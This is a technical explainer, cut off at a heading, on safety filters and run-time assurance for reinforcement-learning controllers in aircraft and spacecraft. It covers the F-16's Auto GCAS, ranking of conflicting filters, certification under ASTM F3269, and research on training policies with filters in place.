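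where $V$ is the airspeed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ the bank angle. At a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres at 200 metres per second and 3.7 kilometres at 250. The first quarter of the turn takes more than 18 seconds at the lower speed, long enough for a fighter to accelerate a good deal. A policy that also had the throttle could therefore widen the very turn that the filter counts on to stay inside a geofence, without sending one unsafe load factor or roll rate. The designer can put the throttle behind the filter as well, or have the backup controller take it over, or compute the turn for the highest speed the aircraft could reach.

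The policy's software can also interfere with the filter. If the two share memory, a bug in the policy's code could overwrite the stored position of the obstacle, and the filter would then enforce the wrong limit. If they share a processor, a policy network that runs too long could delay the filter, which has the same effect as a longer control interval. Running them on separate computers prevents both problems, as does an operating system that gives each program its own memory and a fixed share of processor time.

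Shared sensors are harder to avoid. Suppose the braking vehicle is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at 1 metre per second, but the navigation system puts it 2 metres away. The filter computes $h = 3$ instead of 1 and permits an acceleration of 0.5 when it should require braking at 0.5. A policy that uses the same estimate is wrong at the same time, so the second layer adds no protection against this error. Hobbs and colleagues describe software checks for such cases, including checks for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for incoming data outside a reasonable range. Some designs add a failure monitor, which stops the filter from acting on a failed or outdated sensor signal. This protects the vehicle from a wrong intervention but leaves it without a filter until the signal returns.

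### What happens below the filter

Other control layers often sit between the filter and the actuators. On many aircraft, the filter acts on commands for quantities such as load factor and roll rate, and lower control layers turn these into movements of the control surfaces. On a spacecraft, it may act on a commanded force, which other software divides among the thrusters.

The F-16 tests had several such layers. The pilot's stick commanded a pitch rate and a roll rate. Software converted the pitch rate into a load factor, and the filter blended both commands with those of its backup turn. A Lockheed Martin module then converted the load factor back into a pitch rate. The roll-rate command went unconverted to the layers below, which calculated the elevator, aileron and rudder deflections.

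Filtering at this height keeps the model small. Singletary and colleagues needed only eight state variables because the existing flight control system already handled the fast dynamics, and they represented everything below the filter by two simple lags. For the load factor $N_z$ and its command $u_z$, the model is

$$\dot N_z = \frac{1}{\tau_z}(u_z - N_z),$$

with a time constant $\tau_z$. This equation never overshoots, but the real aircraft did slightly. To get a feel for the size, replace the lag with a second-order response whose damping ratio is 0.7, a typical value for a well-damped system. A sudden command from 1 g to 4 g would then peak at about 4.14 g. Clamping the command at 3.87 g would keep the peak at 4. Singletary and colleagues name this kind of margin as one remedy, and a more detailed actuator model with a limit on the load factor itself as the other.

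For the braking vehicle, a lag can cause a collision. Let the actual acceleration follow the command with a time constant $\tau$, and suppose that the vehicle is accelerating fully when the filter commands full braking. Once the lag has died away, the total stopping distance comes to

$$\frac{v^2}{2} + 2v\tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ seconds and a speed of 1 metre per second, the vehicle needs 70 centimetres to stop instead of 50. A filter that uses the old formula can approve a state from which the vehicle will hit the obstacle, even though the filter sends the right command from then on. The designer can add the acceleration to the state and derive a new safe set, or build the extra distance into the old one.

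A filter may also need other filters at different levels of the control system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for unmanned aircraft in which each layer of control has its own monitor and backup. The innermost filter protects the stability of the aircraft. Above it, one filter checks the commands that steer the aircraft between waypoints, another checks the waypoints, and the highest checks how the mission planner allocates tasks. An outer filter can rely on the layers beneath it as long as each inner filter either meets its guarantee or reports that it can't. If an inner filter reduces a turn without reporting it, an outer filter that needs the full turn to avoid a no-fly zone can no longer guarantee that the aircraft will stay out.

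### Auto GCAS: authority with conditions

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows how much a filter's authority is limited once it enters service. The US Air Force began flying with it in late 2014, after nearly three decades of work by the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin. The aircraft's primary controller is a human pilot.

Auto GCAS is a latched switching filter with an implicit safe set. It continuously predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data, plus a safety buffer. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the profile. The aircraft rolls abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

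On 5 May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The cockpit issued an altitude warning just before 11,000 feet and a pull-up warning at around 8,000, and his instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the recovery and pulled back on the stick, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as adding to the pull the system had already begun.

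The filter needs authority over the controls because an unconscious pilot cannot act on a warning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that a pilot who blacks out under high g is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. An aircraft descending at 900 feet per second loses 10,800 feet in the first 12 seconds. The Navy's Super Hornets have had a system that only warns the pilot and suggests a way out. The Navy's 2026 budget request described Auto GCAS as an improvement that could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades, and Aviation Week reports that the service will now begin to install it.

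Such an upgrade requires a better prediction and software that runs where it can move the control surfaces, so the Navy plans to change the flight control computer as well as the digital map computer. Older F-16s had analogue flight control computers, and engineers had to add digital cards before these aircraft could run Auto GCAS.

#### Why preventing collisions comes third

In Auto GCAS, preventing collisions has lower priority than doing no harm and not interfering. The conceptual requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list under these three headings give the pilot surprising power over the filter. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection and switch the whole system off. The system must announce when a recovery begins and ends, record data about each one, and alert the pilot if the aircraft is too slow for a recovery. It must not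 act when the angle of attack is excessively high, and interlocks also block it during refuelling and landing, at low speed, and when subsystems have failed.

The order follows from how rarely a collision avoidance system is needed. If an F-16 fleet met a real collision threat once in 100,000 flight hours and the filter raised a false alarm once in 10,000, ten of every eleven recoveries would be unnecessary. Each would put an aircraft into a 5 g pull during formation flight or an attack run. One pilot in a psychological study of the system expected that a single false recovery would lead pilots to turn it off. The false alarm rate therefore affects safety, because the filter can't prevent collisions once pilots have turned it off.

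This is the purpose of the 1.5-second criterion from the 1995 pilot study. It refers to the "time available", which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. The pilots flew at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and after each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the recovery. At the 2016 dive's average descent rate, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. For low flying, the pilot can select a mode with smaller buffers and accept less protection.

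The same measure applies to the braking vehicle's filters. If the vehicle is moving at 1 metre per second and the policy proposes to coast, full braking must begin half a metre from the obstacle. A projection filter with $\alpha(h) = h$ starts to brake at 1.5 metres, with 1 second available. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ it starts at 2.5 metres, with 2 seconds available, and fails the F-16's test. The comparison is a little unfair to projection filters, because their first corrections are far gentler than a 5 g pull and early interventions do not annoy a neural network as they would a pilot. Unnecessary interventions still waste time and fuel.

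The F-16's pilot can override the filter, which otherwise has final authority. This exception works because the override requires a deliberate act. A disoriented or unconscious pilot is unlikely to perform one, and a conscious pilot may have information the filter lacks, such as knowledge of an error in the terrain data. A learned policy with access to the same switch would be an unfiltered policy, so if a vehicle with a learned controller has an override, that override belongs to a human supervisor or another trusted monitor. The experimental F-16 follows this pattern. Its pilot could disengage the blended filter, and separate safety trips hand the aircraft from an experimental controller to a safety pilot.

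#### The record

Air Combat Command reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights, with no failures. If $n$ trials are independent, resemble real use and produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the failure rate below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 1,670 recoveries, that limit is about 1 failure in 560.

In service, the published totals differ because officials disagree about three incidents in F-22s.

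| Source | F-16s saved | F-22s saved | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Lockheed Martin (undated page) | 12 | not included | 13 |
| The Aviationist, citing the Air Force's 2022 count | 12 | 3 | not stated |

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains the disagreement. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, while Lockheed Martin, following an internal Defense Department analysis, accepts only the one over Alaska in June 2020. There, the system righted an inverted aircraft that was diving at about 600 miles per hour. In the 2016 case, the software sounded an alert and the disoriented pilot pulled up without further help, so it shows the success of a warning rather than of a filter that can take control. The F-22's version enforces a minimum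 altitude that the pilot sets, whereas the F-16's adjusts to the terrain below.

By the latest figures, the system has saved 12 F-16s with 13 people aboard, plus between one and three F-22s. These totals don't include rates of missed threats or false alarms, but they do show that a filter with a simple manoeuvre can hold authority over a highly skilled controller for years and keep that controller's trust. It helped that pilots learn the same roll and pull in training. NAVAIR (2025), the US Navy's aviation command, says the F-16 saves prompted the Marine Corps to push for a similar system in its older Hornets.

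It is less clear how far the filter's record with pilots applies to learned policies. Pilots already try to avoid the ground and seldom bring an F-16 to the point where the filter has to act, while a policy might do so every few minutes.

### When filters disagree

An aircraft may need protection from the ground, from other aircraft and from restricted airspace at the same time. If each hazard has its own filter, every filter may be designed to have final authority over the same actuators.

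When two filters in series conflict, their order determines which hazard takes priority, perhaps without anyone having intended it. The braking vehicle has an obstacle in front and a pursuer behind. At some moment, the obstacle filter accepts only commands of −0.5 or less, the pursuer filter accepts only commands of −0.2 or more, and the policy proposes 1. If the obstacle filter comes first, it lowers the command to −0.5, the pursuer filter raises it to −0.2, and the vehicle brakes too little for the obstacle. If the pursuer filter comes first, it passes the proposal unchanged, the obstacle filter lowers it to −0.5, and the pursuer gets too close.

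It is better to rank hazards explicitly than to leave their order to chance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a network of separate filters, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, in which each hazard has its own monitor and recovery controller. When several hazards threaten at once, a decision module deals with the most critical one first and then the next, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify each filter separately and add new ones quickly. But an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence may pull up first and cross the geofence while doing so. That could be acceptable over an empty training range but much less so at a national border. The decision module is also the hardest part to verify, because it has to handle every combination of threats.

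The alternative is to design one filter for all the hazards. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System combines Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft. It rules out evasive manoeuvres that would fly the aircraft into the ground, then chooses one of the rest that avoids the other aircraft. In a ranked network, there might be no such manoeuvre left by the time the second filter takes over. Hobbs and colleagues judge that the integrated solution performs better but costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

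When one of the braking vehicle's filters requires a command of −0.5 or less and the other requires −0.2 or more, a single filter with both constraints can't satisfy them either, so it also needs a ranking. The advantage of a single filter is that it acts earlier. Its joint safe set excludes every state from which the vehicle cannot avoid both hazards, so it starts to act while one command can still meet both limits. Separate filters don't act at that point because each limit is still easy to meet on its own.

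The blended filter on the F-16 uses this second approach on a small scale. Its single backup turn suits both the geofence and the altitude limits because it takes the aircraft away from the fence and holds altitude. A third hazard, such as another aircraft in the path of the turn, would require a different backup manoeuvre. In her interview with Castrejon, Hobbs named combining several safety systems as one of the biggest current challenges.

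### Moving the burden of proof

In practice, the argument for giving the filter the last word matters most in certification. A certifying body needs evidence that a system meets its criteria, which is hard to produce for a neural network. By the rule of thumb above, it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to support a rate below one failure in a billion flight hours by testing alone. For a single aircraft, that is about 340,000 years of continuous flight, and strictly the count starts again after each retraining. Some methods prove properties of a network directly, but Hobbs and colleagues consider the complexity of these systems an obstacle to rigorous guarantees in many cases.

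With a filter in the loop, the applicant can focus most of the evidence on a much smaller piece of software, made up of the monitor, the backup controller and the logic that chooses between commands. For a switching filter on the braking vehicle, this might be a few dozen lines of code. The policy then need not be verified to the usual standard.

ASTM F3269 turned this idea into ASTM International's first standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as following the Simplex pattern. An aircraft may contain a complex function that current certification methods cannot cover, provided that trusted components can detect when the function is about to cross a safety boundary and replace its output. Those trusted components are the ones that need heavy verification. The standard also allows several recovery functions at the same level, for example one each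 for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones, so designers must again decide how to rank them. The first edition covered switching, and a second allowed for other kinds of filter, including those that optimise.

Engineers disagree about which parts of a filter to verify for certification. Some verify the backup controller in advance. Others verify only the monitor and treat the backup controller as a black box, whose recoveries the monitor checks by simulation. The second approach allows more capable manoeuvres, but it needs much more computing power, and the certifier has to trust the simulation. Size, power, vibration and radiation often limit the onboard computer, so Hobbs and colleagues expect simple filters to be preferred to optimal ones in some vehicles. A rule such as "climb at a fixed rate" is also easier to explain to a pilot and to retrofit to an old aircraft.

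A standard describes how to build the case, but regulators still have to accept it. The Air Current reports intense debate in the aviation industry over how to assure machine learning for flight.

### Why the policy still matters

Hobbs and colleagues expect run time assurance to increase confidence in safety, but not to replace "some level of confidence in the safety of a primary controller".

A short calculation supports them. If the policy brings the vehicle to the point where it needs the filter $d$ times per flight hour, and the filter fails on a fraction $q$ of those occasions, the rate of accidents is roughly

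$$d \times q.$$

The proof assumes a perfect filter, with $q = 0$, so $d$ does not matter. A real filter depends on sensors, a processor and a model, so $q$ is a small positive number. Suppose $q = 1/560$, the smallest value that 1,670 successful recoveries can establish by themselves. Accidents would then stay below one in a billion hours only if the policy needed the filter less than once in 1.8 million hours. A policy that needed it once an hour would cause an accident about every 560 hours. Proofs and component tests can support a much smaller $q$ than flight tests alone, but the accident rate is still $qd$. This formula underestimates the rate if the same fault, such as a frozen position estimate, both causes the policy's error and disables the filter.

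The interlocks also prevent Auto GCAS from acting during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft has to approach the ground or another aircraft on purpose and an abrupt pull-up could cause an accident. In those phases, the pilot alone keeps the aircraft safe. A learned policy behind a filter with the same interlocks would have to be trustworthy on its own when flying close to the ground or a few metres from a tanker.

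## Should the policy be trained with the filter in place?

A designer can train the policy alone and add the filter for flight, or train it with the filter from the first simulated flight. Most recent evidence favours training with the filter, provided that the filter passes nearly every safe command. The choice matters because a filtered vehicle's accident rate depends partly on how often the policy needs the filter, and training has a large effect on that.

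### Which command the algorithm stores

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from samples $(x, u, r, x')$ of a state, a command, the reward and the next state. When a filter changes some of the commands, the designer has to decide whether $u$ records the policy's original command or the filtered one.

If the designer adds the filter only at deployment, the vehicle executes whatever the policy proposes during training. The policy can learn from crashes in simulation without damaging a real vehicle. But because it was trained without the filter, it may keep proposing commands in flight that the filter blocks, which is how chatter starts.

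The designer can instead treat the filter as part of the environment. The algorithm then stores the policy's action, $u_{RL}$, while the reward and the next state result from the filtered action, $u_{safe}$. The algorithm needs no changes, because the filter only alters the vehicle's dynamics slightly.

Or the designer can make the filter the last layer of the policy. The algorithm stores $u_{safe}$ and passes gradients back through the projection. By the chain rule,

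$$\nabla_\theta u_{safe} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{RL}}\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x),$$

where the first factor is the change in the executed command per unit of change in the proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. Training can still go very differently in the two cases.

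### How projection erases the learning signal

When the braking vehicle is again at $p = -1$, $v = 1$, a projection filter with $\alpha(h) = h$ allows commands up to −0.5. Proposals of −0.4, 0 and 1 therefore all become −0.5 and lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows a given command in a given state, then shift the policy towards commands with higher estimates. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives the same estimate for every proposal above −0.5. Its slope there is zero, so the update leaves a policy that proposes 0 unchanged. This does not reduce the return if −0.5 is the best permitted command, but if the best is −0.7, the update does not move the policy towards it.

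If the filter is part of the policy, the critic only has to evaluate permitted commands, but the signal disappears in the chain rule. Above −0.5 the executed command does not change with the proposal, so $\partial F/\partial u_{RL} = 0$. With several actuators, only part of the signal is lost. For one active constraint $a \cdot u + b \ge 0$,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{RL}} = I - \frac{a\,a^T}{\|a\|^2},$$

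which removes any change along $a$ and keeps the rest. For the tumbling spacecraft whose filter turned the torques $(1, -1, 1)$ into $(0.46, -1, 0.28)$, a proposal of $(1.6, -1, 1.8)$ gives exactly the same result. The algorithm can still learn about the torque on the second axis, but it gets no information about whether the policy is asking for far too much torque in the direction of the spin. Where several constraints meet at a corner, more directions vanish.

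The learning signal is lost more reliably when the gradient passes through the filter, because the formula above removes it exactly every time. A learned critic is never exactly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to improve. Random exploration also helps. If the policy draws its commands from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, about 16% of them fall below −0.5, and the algorithm can compare their results with the others. For one class of algorithms with random commands, including A2C (advantage actor-critic), Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates. The critic in these algorithms estimates only the value of states, and both arrangements use the probability of the original proposal in the update.

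The experiments compared treating the filter as part of the environment with passing gradients through it. The tasks were a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point mass navigating around obstacles, and a building's energy system. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, the two methods did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly higher returns, because several of the runs that passed gradients through the filter never converged.

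### Penalties for intervention

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty when the filter changes a command, most simply

$$w\,\|u_{RL} - u_{safe}\|^2.$$

With $w = 1$, the proposals of 1, 0 and −0.4 incur penalties of 2.25, 0.25 and 0.01 points, so training again favours proposals closer to the permitted range. The penalty also discourages fast approaches that would lead to interventions several seconds later, because the critic's estimates include future penalties.

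When the gradient passes through the filter, a penalty in the reward can't restore the part of the gradient that the projection removed, so designers add the squared distance between the proposed and filtered actions directly to the policy's training loss. This term ignores later interventions, and it can push a proposal only as far as the edge of the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic for future penalties, whose gradient bypasses the filter. With one or the other of these additions, passing gradients through the filter matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks with TD3, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

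Penalties can reduce task performance, because the policy no longer maximises the task reward alone. In the same experiments, a large $w$ badly hurt performance on the pendulum when the filter was part of the environment. In the navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, every kind of penalty made A2C slightly worse.

### The 2022 ablation study

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of these choices for aerospace tasks. Hamilton and colleagues had found that earlier papers on safe reinforcement learning often gave their own methods easier starting conditions or better tuning. Once they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared. For their own study, they trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations.

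The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking tasks used switching filters and barrier-based projection filters, each with an explicit or an implicit safe set. The pendulum task used only a switching filter with an implicit safe set. The algorithms were PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is on-policy and learns only from samples collected by the current policy, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which is off-policy and also reuses samples from earlier versions of the policy.

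For each of these, Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways to train:

- no filter and no penalty;
- no filter, but a penalty for breaking a limit;
- a filter, with $u_{RL}$ stored and no penalty;
- a filter, with $u_{RL}$ stored and a fixed penalty for each intervention;
- a filter, with $u_{safe}$ stored as though the policy had proposed it.

They then tested every trained policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. Some policies had come to depend on the filter. In two-dimensional docking with PPO and an implicit switching filter, policies trained without an intervention penalty docked on 92% of flights with the filter on and 34% with it off. With the penalty, the gap narrowed to 73% with the filter on and 46% with it off. In three dimensions, the penalised policies docked about as often with the filter (89%) as without it (92%). The pendulum policies showed no dependence,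 whether or not they were trained with a penalty. Results also varied between seeds, so two policies trained the same way could differ in how much they needed the filter.

Storing $u_{safe}$ without passing gradients through the filter worked worst with PPO. In two-dimensional docking with an explicit switching filter, these policies never docked. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. Later theory suggests that training also failed because PPO's update assumes the stored command was sampled from the policy's own distribution, whereas $u_{safe}$ came from the filter. Markgraf and colleagues use an unbiased estimate that keeps the probability of the policy's original proposal.

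Of the four filters, the explicit switching filter worked best for learning. It intervenes late, which leaves the policy free to try more commands, whereas a projection filter corrects commands earlier and produces more repetitive data. The study also found that on-policy learning gained more from a filter than off-policy learning. That finding is weak, because SAC hardly ever docked in any configuration and the docking tasks' designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind.

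Hamilton and colleagues found that the most consistent performer used no filter, the result least favorable to filtered training. Overall, penalizing the policy for breaking limits in a simulator without a filter worked at least as well as filtered training. They recommend training with a filter, and a penalty when it intervenes, only where training itself has to be safe.

### When filtering costs nothing

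Three years later, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a filter need not lower the return that a policy can eventually reach. The theorem is about a "perfect" filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, the executed command keeps the vehicle in that set.
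2. If the proposed command already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The best return with such a filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Any policy behind the filter is safe, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy, and the filter never alters the best safe policy because all of that policy's commands are already safe. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered one, because the filter only changes the dynamics and the reward. The proof also requires that training flights start in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the vehicle, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and that the policy flies with the same filter after training.

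The second condition rules out many filters used in practice. For the braking vehicle, the switching filter that tests $h \ge 0$ after the next step meets the condition, but the projection filter with $\alpha(h) = h$ does not, because at $p = -1$, $v = 1$ it changes a harmless command to coast into half-strength braking. If the reward favours a quick approach, a policy trained behind that filter may approach more slowly than necessary. A projection filter can meet the condition if it uses the least strict discrete-time rule, because the theorem restricts which commands the filter may change but allows it to replace them with any safe command.

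Oh and colleagues tested the idea with SAC and a simulated car in two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Their filter accepted a command only if a simulation showed that a learned fallback manoeuvre could then bring the car to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered SAC. In the task where the car earns points for circling fast inside a walled square, the filtered policy also learned faster, probably because it spent less time hitting the walls. In the other task, driving to a goal, the unfiltered policy rarely got into unsafe situations, and the filter had little effect on learning speed.

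An ablation in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens if the policy never trains through the filter. The method learns a filter from data and trains the policy with PPO on the task reward alone, with no penalty for interventions. One test system is the braking vehicle with a wall on each side. It has the same acceleration limits, and the reward pulls it towards points beyond the walls. The best possible controller scores −219.37:

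| Training | Return | Safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter, policy trained through it | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learned filter, policy trained without it | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| Exact barrier function, policy trained through it | −219.40 | 100% |
| Cautious barrier function, policy trained through it | −241.39 | 99.95% |

Leaving the filter out of the policy's training lowered performance by about 10 points. In the circling-car task, the return fell by more than half, from 19.20 to 8.96. A worse filter may explain part of the drop, because the filter learned alongside the policy, and a policy that hasn't adapted to the filter proposes more unsafe commands. But a policy trained from scratch with a finished, fixed filter in place did nearly as well as the full method in both tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from the policy adapting to the filter.

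The last row shows why the theorem's second condition matters. Its barrier function comes from a simplified model that ignores the acceleration limit, and training through this filter lost more than twice as much performance as leaving a good filter out of training. Training through a filter with the exact barrier function lost almost none, so the problem is the simplified barrier function, not barrier filters in general.

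In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) also found that a filter helps when the policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals reduce communication but make a fall more likely. When they removed the switching filter and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a planar quadrotor. They removed the filter and the penalty together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

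Haroon and colleagues' results contradict the 2022 finding about algorithms. PPO either fell back to the shortest interval or kept triggering the filter, while the off-policy methods learned well. They attribute this to the penalties of 100 points for an intervention and 1,000 for a crash. These events are rare, and an off-policy method can reuse the few samples that contain them. Since PPO worked in *FAITH* and SAC worked for Oh and colleagues, the reward and its penalties probably matter more than whether the algorithm is on-policy.

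If no filter exists at the start, the algorithm can learn one along with the policy. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter inside a learned model of the system to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the filter allows more actions. After each filter update, they retrain the policy from scratch to maximise its return with the filter in place. In tests on a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, this method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established safe learning methods.

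A policy trained with the filter in place can still come to depend on it. Under the theorem, two policies are equally good if they result in the same executed commands, even if one brakes by itself and the other always proposes full acceleration and relies on the filter to brake. But a real filter can fail, and then only the first policy brakes.

### A controller that adapts in flight

Some controllers continue to adapt after training, and a filter can make them adapt wrongly. An adaptive flight controller usually contains a reference model, which describes how quickly a tracking error should shrink if the aircraft behaved as designed. When the real error differs from the reference, the controller treats the difference as a sign that its aerodynamic data are wrong and corrects its commands. But a safety filter also makes the aircraft deviate from the reference, and the controller then adapts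 to counteract the filter's change.

This escalates in the braking vehicle example. Suppose the filter allows at most −0.5 and a fixed controller proposes 1. The vehicle accelerates by 1.5 less than the reference model predicts, so the adaptive part adds 1.5 and the proposal becomes 2.5. The filter still sends −0.5, so the shortfall grows to 3. If the state stayed the same, the next correction would raise the proposal to 4. When the limit no longer applies, the adaptive part is still making a large correction, even though the vehicle never had a fault.

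*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke et al., September 2026) solves this by hiding the filter's changes from the learner. In the study, led from the German Aerospace Center, a conventional controller flies the aircraft, and a policy trained with PPO adjusts estimates of the errors in the aerodynamic model. A projection filter then limits roll angle, pitch angle and rotation rates.

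In simplified form, let $e$ be the tracking error, $k$ the rate at which the conventional controller reduces it, $\Delta$ the effect of the unknown aerodynamics and $\nu_{ad}$ the learned correction. If $u_{RL}$ stands for the combined proposal of the conventional controller and the policy, the filter's change has the effect $\nu_h = g(x)(u_{RL} - u_{safe})$, and

$$\dot e = -ke + \nu_{ad} + \Delta - \nu_h.$$

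The flight computer knows both the proposed and the executed command, so it can calculate $\nu_h$ and put the same term into the reference model:

$$\dot e_{ref} = -k e_{ref} - \nu_h.$$

The learner receives only the difference $e_m = e - e_{ref}$. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$\dot e_m = -k e_m + \nu_{ad} + \Delta,$$

and the filter has dropped out. The best correction is now $\nu_{ad} = -\Delta$, which cancels the aerodynamic error and nothing else. Without the extra term in the reference model, the best correction would be $\nu_{ad} = -\Delta + \nu_h$, so the learner would add back exactly what the filter took away. Engineers call the technique pseudo-control hedging. Johnson and Calise introduced it in 2000 for actuators that reach their limits, which cause the same problem.

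Raguse and colleagues simulated an aircraft that changes course, altitude and speed. At about 35 and 65 seconds, the guidance system commanded attitudes beyond the 30-degree limits on roll and pitch, and the filter intervened. With hedging, the aircraft stopped following the guidance commands while a limit applied, and the learned correction did not counteract the filter. Without hedging, the learned estimates grew until they reached the bounds the designers had set, which could make the aircraft less stable. The evidence comes from a single simulated scenario, but the cancellation in the equations does not depend on it.

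Hiding the filter makes sense here, even though *FAITH* gained so much from training through it, because the policy has a different job. A policy that plans an approach has to account for the filter to find the best route, while an adaptive correction only has to estimate aerodynamic errors, for which the filter's changes are irrelevant. Hedging also lets the designer train the correction without the filter and change the filter later.

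### Testing for dependence

The basic test is the one from the 2022 study, which is to fly the finished policy in simulation with and without the filter from the same range of starting states. A large drop in success without the filter means that the policy depends on it. But success rates can miss dependence, as the averages for two-dimensional docking with PPO and an explicit switching filter show:

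| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per flight, filter on | Violations per flight, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Policies trained with a filter and no intervention penalty depended on the filter, although their success rate did not show it. The filter intervened on 242 of the 349 steps in an average flight, and without it the spacecraft broke a limit on about two thirds of its steps. These policies flew too fast for most of the approach and slowed down only in time to dock. Adding an intervention penalty nearly eliminated this behavior without reducing the success rate.

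Cautious projection filters and blended filters also change safe commands, so for these filters it is more useful to count the proposed commands that would have taken the vehicle out of the safe set and to record the size of the corrections. To estimate how many times per hour the policy needs the filter, a designer should also count each run of consecutive interventions as one.

The count of filter interventions should include conditions that differ from training. On the cart with a pole, Haroon and colleagues' filter intervened on 0.04% of steps at the designed mass and on 13.9% when the real mass was 30% lower, though every run still ended safely. Training with random variations in mass of up to 40% removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance.

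## What have tests with learned spacecraft controllers shown?

In simulation, safety filters have nearly eliminated limit violations by learned spacecraft controllers. The filtered controllers took a few per cent more time and, in one study, used almost 50% more fuel. There is much less evidence from hardware. In a laboratory demonstration, the simulated spacecraft crossed the collision boundary when the filter used measured positions.

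### Why spacecraft became the main test bed

Spacecraft operators have several reasons to want controllers that need little supervision. Lu and colleagues list communication delays, intermittent links and growing fleets, and Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024) also cite the burden that growing fleets place on human operators. Operators also cannot see a satellite act and have to rely on telemetry, according to a fact sheet from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2024). They may therefore learn of a bad command only after the satellite has carried it out.

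The motion of spacecraft also suits the method. Most of the studies involve two vehicles, a passive target in a circular orbit and an active spacecraft that approaches or inspects it. Let $x$ be the active spacecraft's distance from the target in the direction away from the Earth, $y$ its distance along the orbit and $z$ its distance out of the orbital plane. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations describe how it moves:

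$$\ddot x = 3n^2x + 2n\dot y + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}.$$

Here $n$ is the target's orbital rate, $F$ the thrust and $m$ the mass. The equations hold when the distance to the target is small compared with the size of the orbit. They are linear, and the thrust enters them as a projection filter requires.

They also describe slow motion. With the usual value of $n = 0.001027$ radians per second, one orbit takes 102 minutes. At 100 metres from the target, the term $3n^2x$ is about 0.0003 metres per second squared, while a 1-newton thruster gives a 12-kilogram spacecraft more than 250 times that acceleration. A policy can therefore hold one command for ten seconds, which would be far too long for an aircraft near the ground.

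Much of the evidence comes from STARS, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme that funded the inspection, quadrotor and processor studies described below. The programme aims to combine learned control of several satellites with run time assurance and human supervision, according to an overview of it, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025).

### Docking

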